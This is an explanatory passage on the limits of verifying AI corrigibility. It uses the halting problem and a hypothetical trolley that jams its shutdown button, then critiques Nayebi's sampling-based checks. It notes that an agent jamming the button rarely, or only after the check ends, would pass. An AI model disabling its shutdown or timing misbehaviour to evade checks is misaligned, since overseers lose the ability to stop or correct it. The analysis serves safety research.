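The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. For any program P, we can design a trolley that runs P in the background, stands still while P runs, and jams the shutdown button if P stops. The trolley misbehaves exactly when P stops, so a procedure that could always tell whether such a trolley would misbehave could also solve the halting problem. Therefore, no such procedure exists.

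The result applies to any checker, including a person, however much an agent knows about itself. The coffee robot can still follow an instruction to build only corrigible successors, because it chooses what to build. It can't sort every possible program into safe and unsafe, but it can build only designs it can verify, such as software that checks the button before every movement. It will reject some designs that would have been safe. As in Vingean reflection, the robot's confidence comes from the design, so it must represent enough of a design to recognise whether it is a kind it can verify.

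Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to such designs, and proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps instead. According to Proposition 5, a randomised procedure can do this efficiently without revealing the agent's code or its users' data. If the checker works by sampling runs, an unsafe agent could still pass. A trolley that jams the button in one run in a million would almost certainly pass a thousand trials, and one that waits to jam it until the step after the check ends would pass every time.
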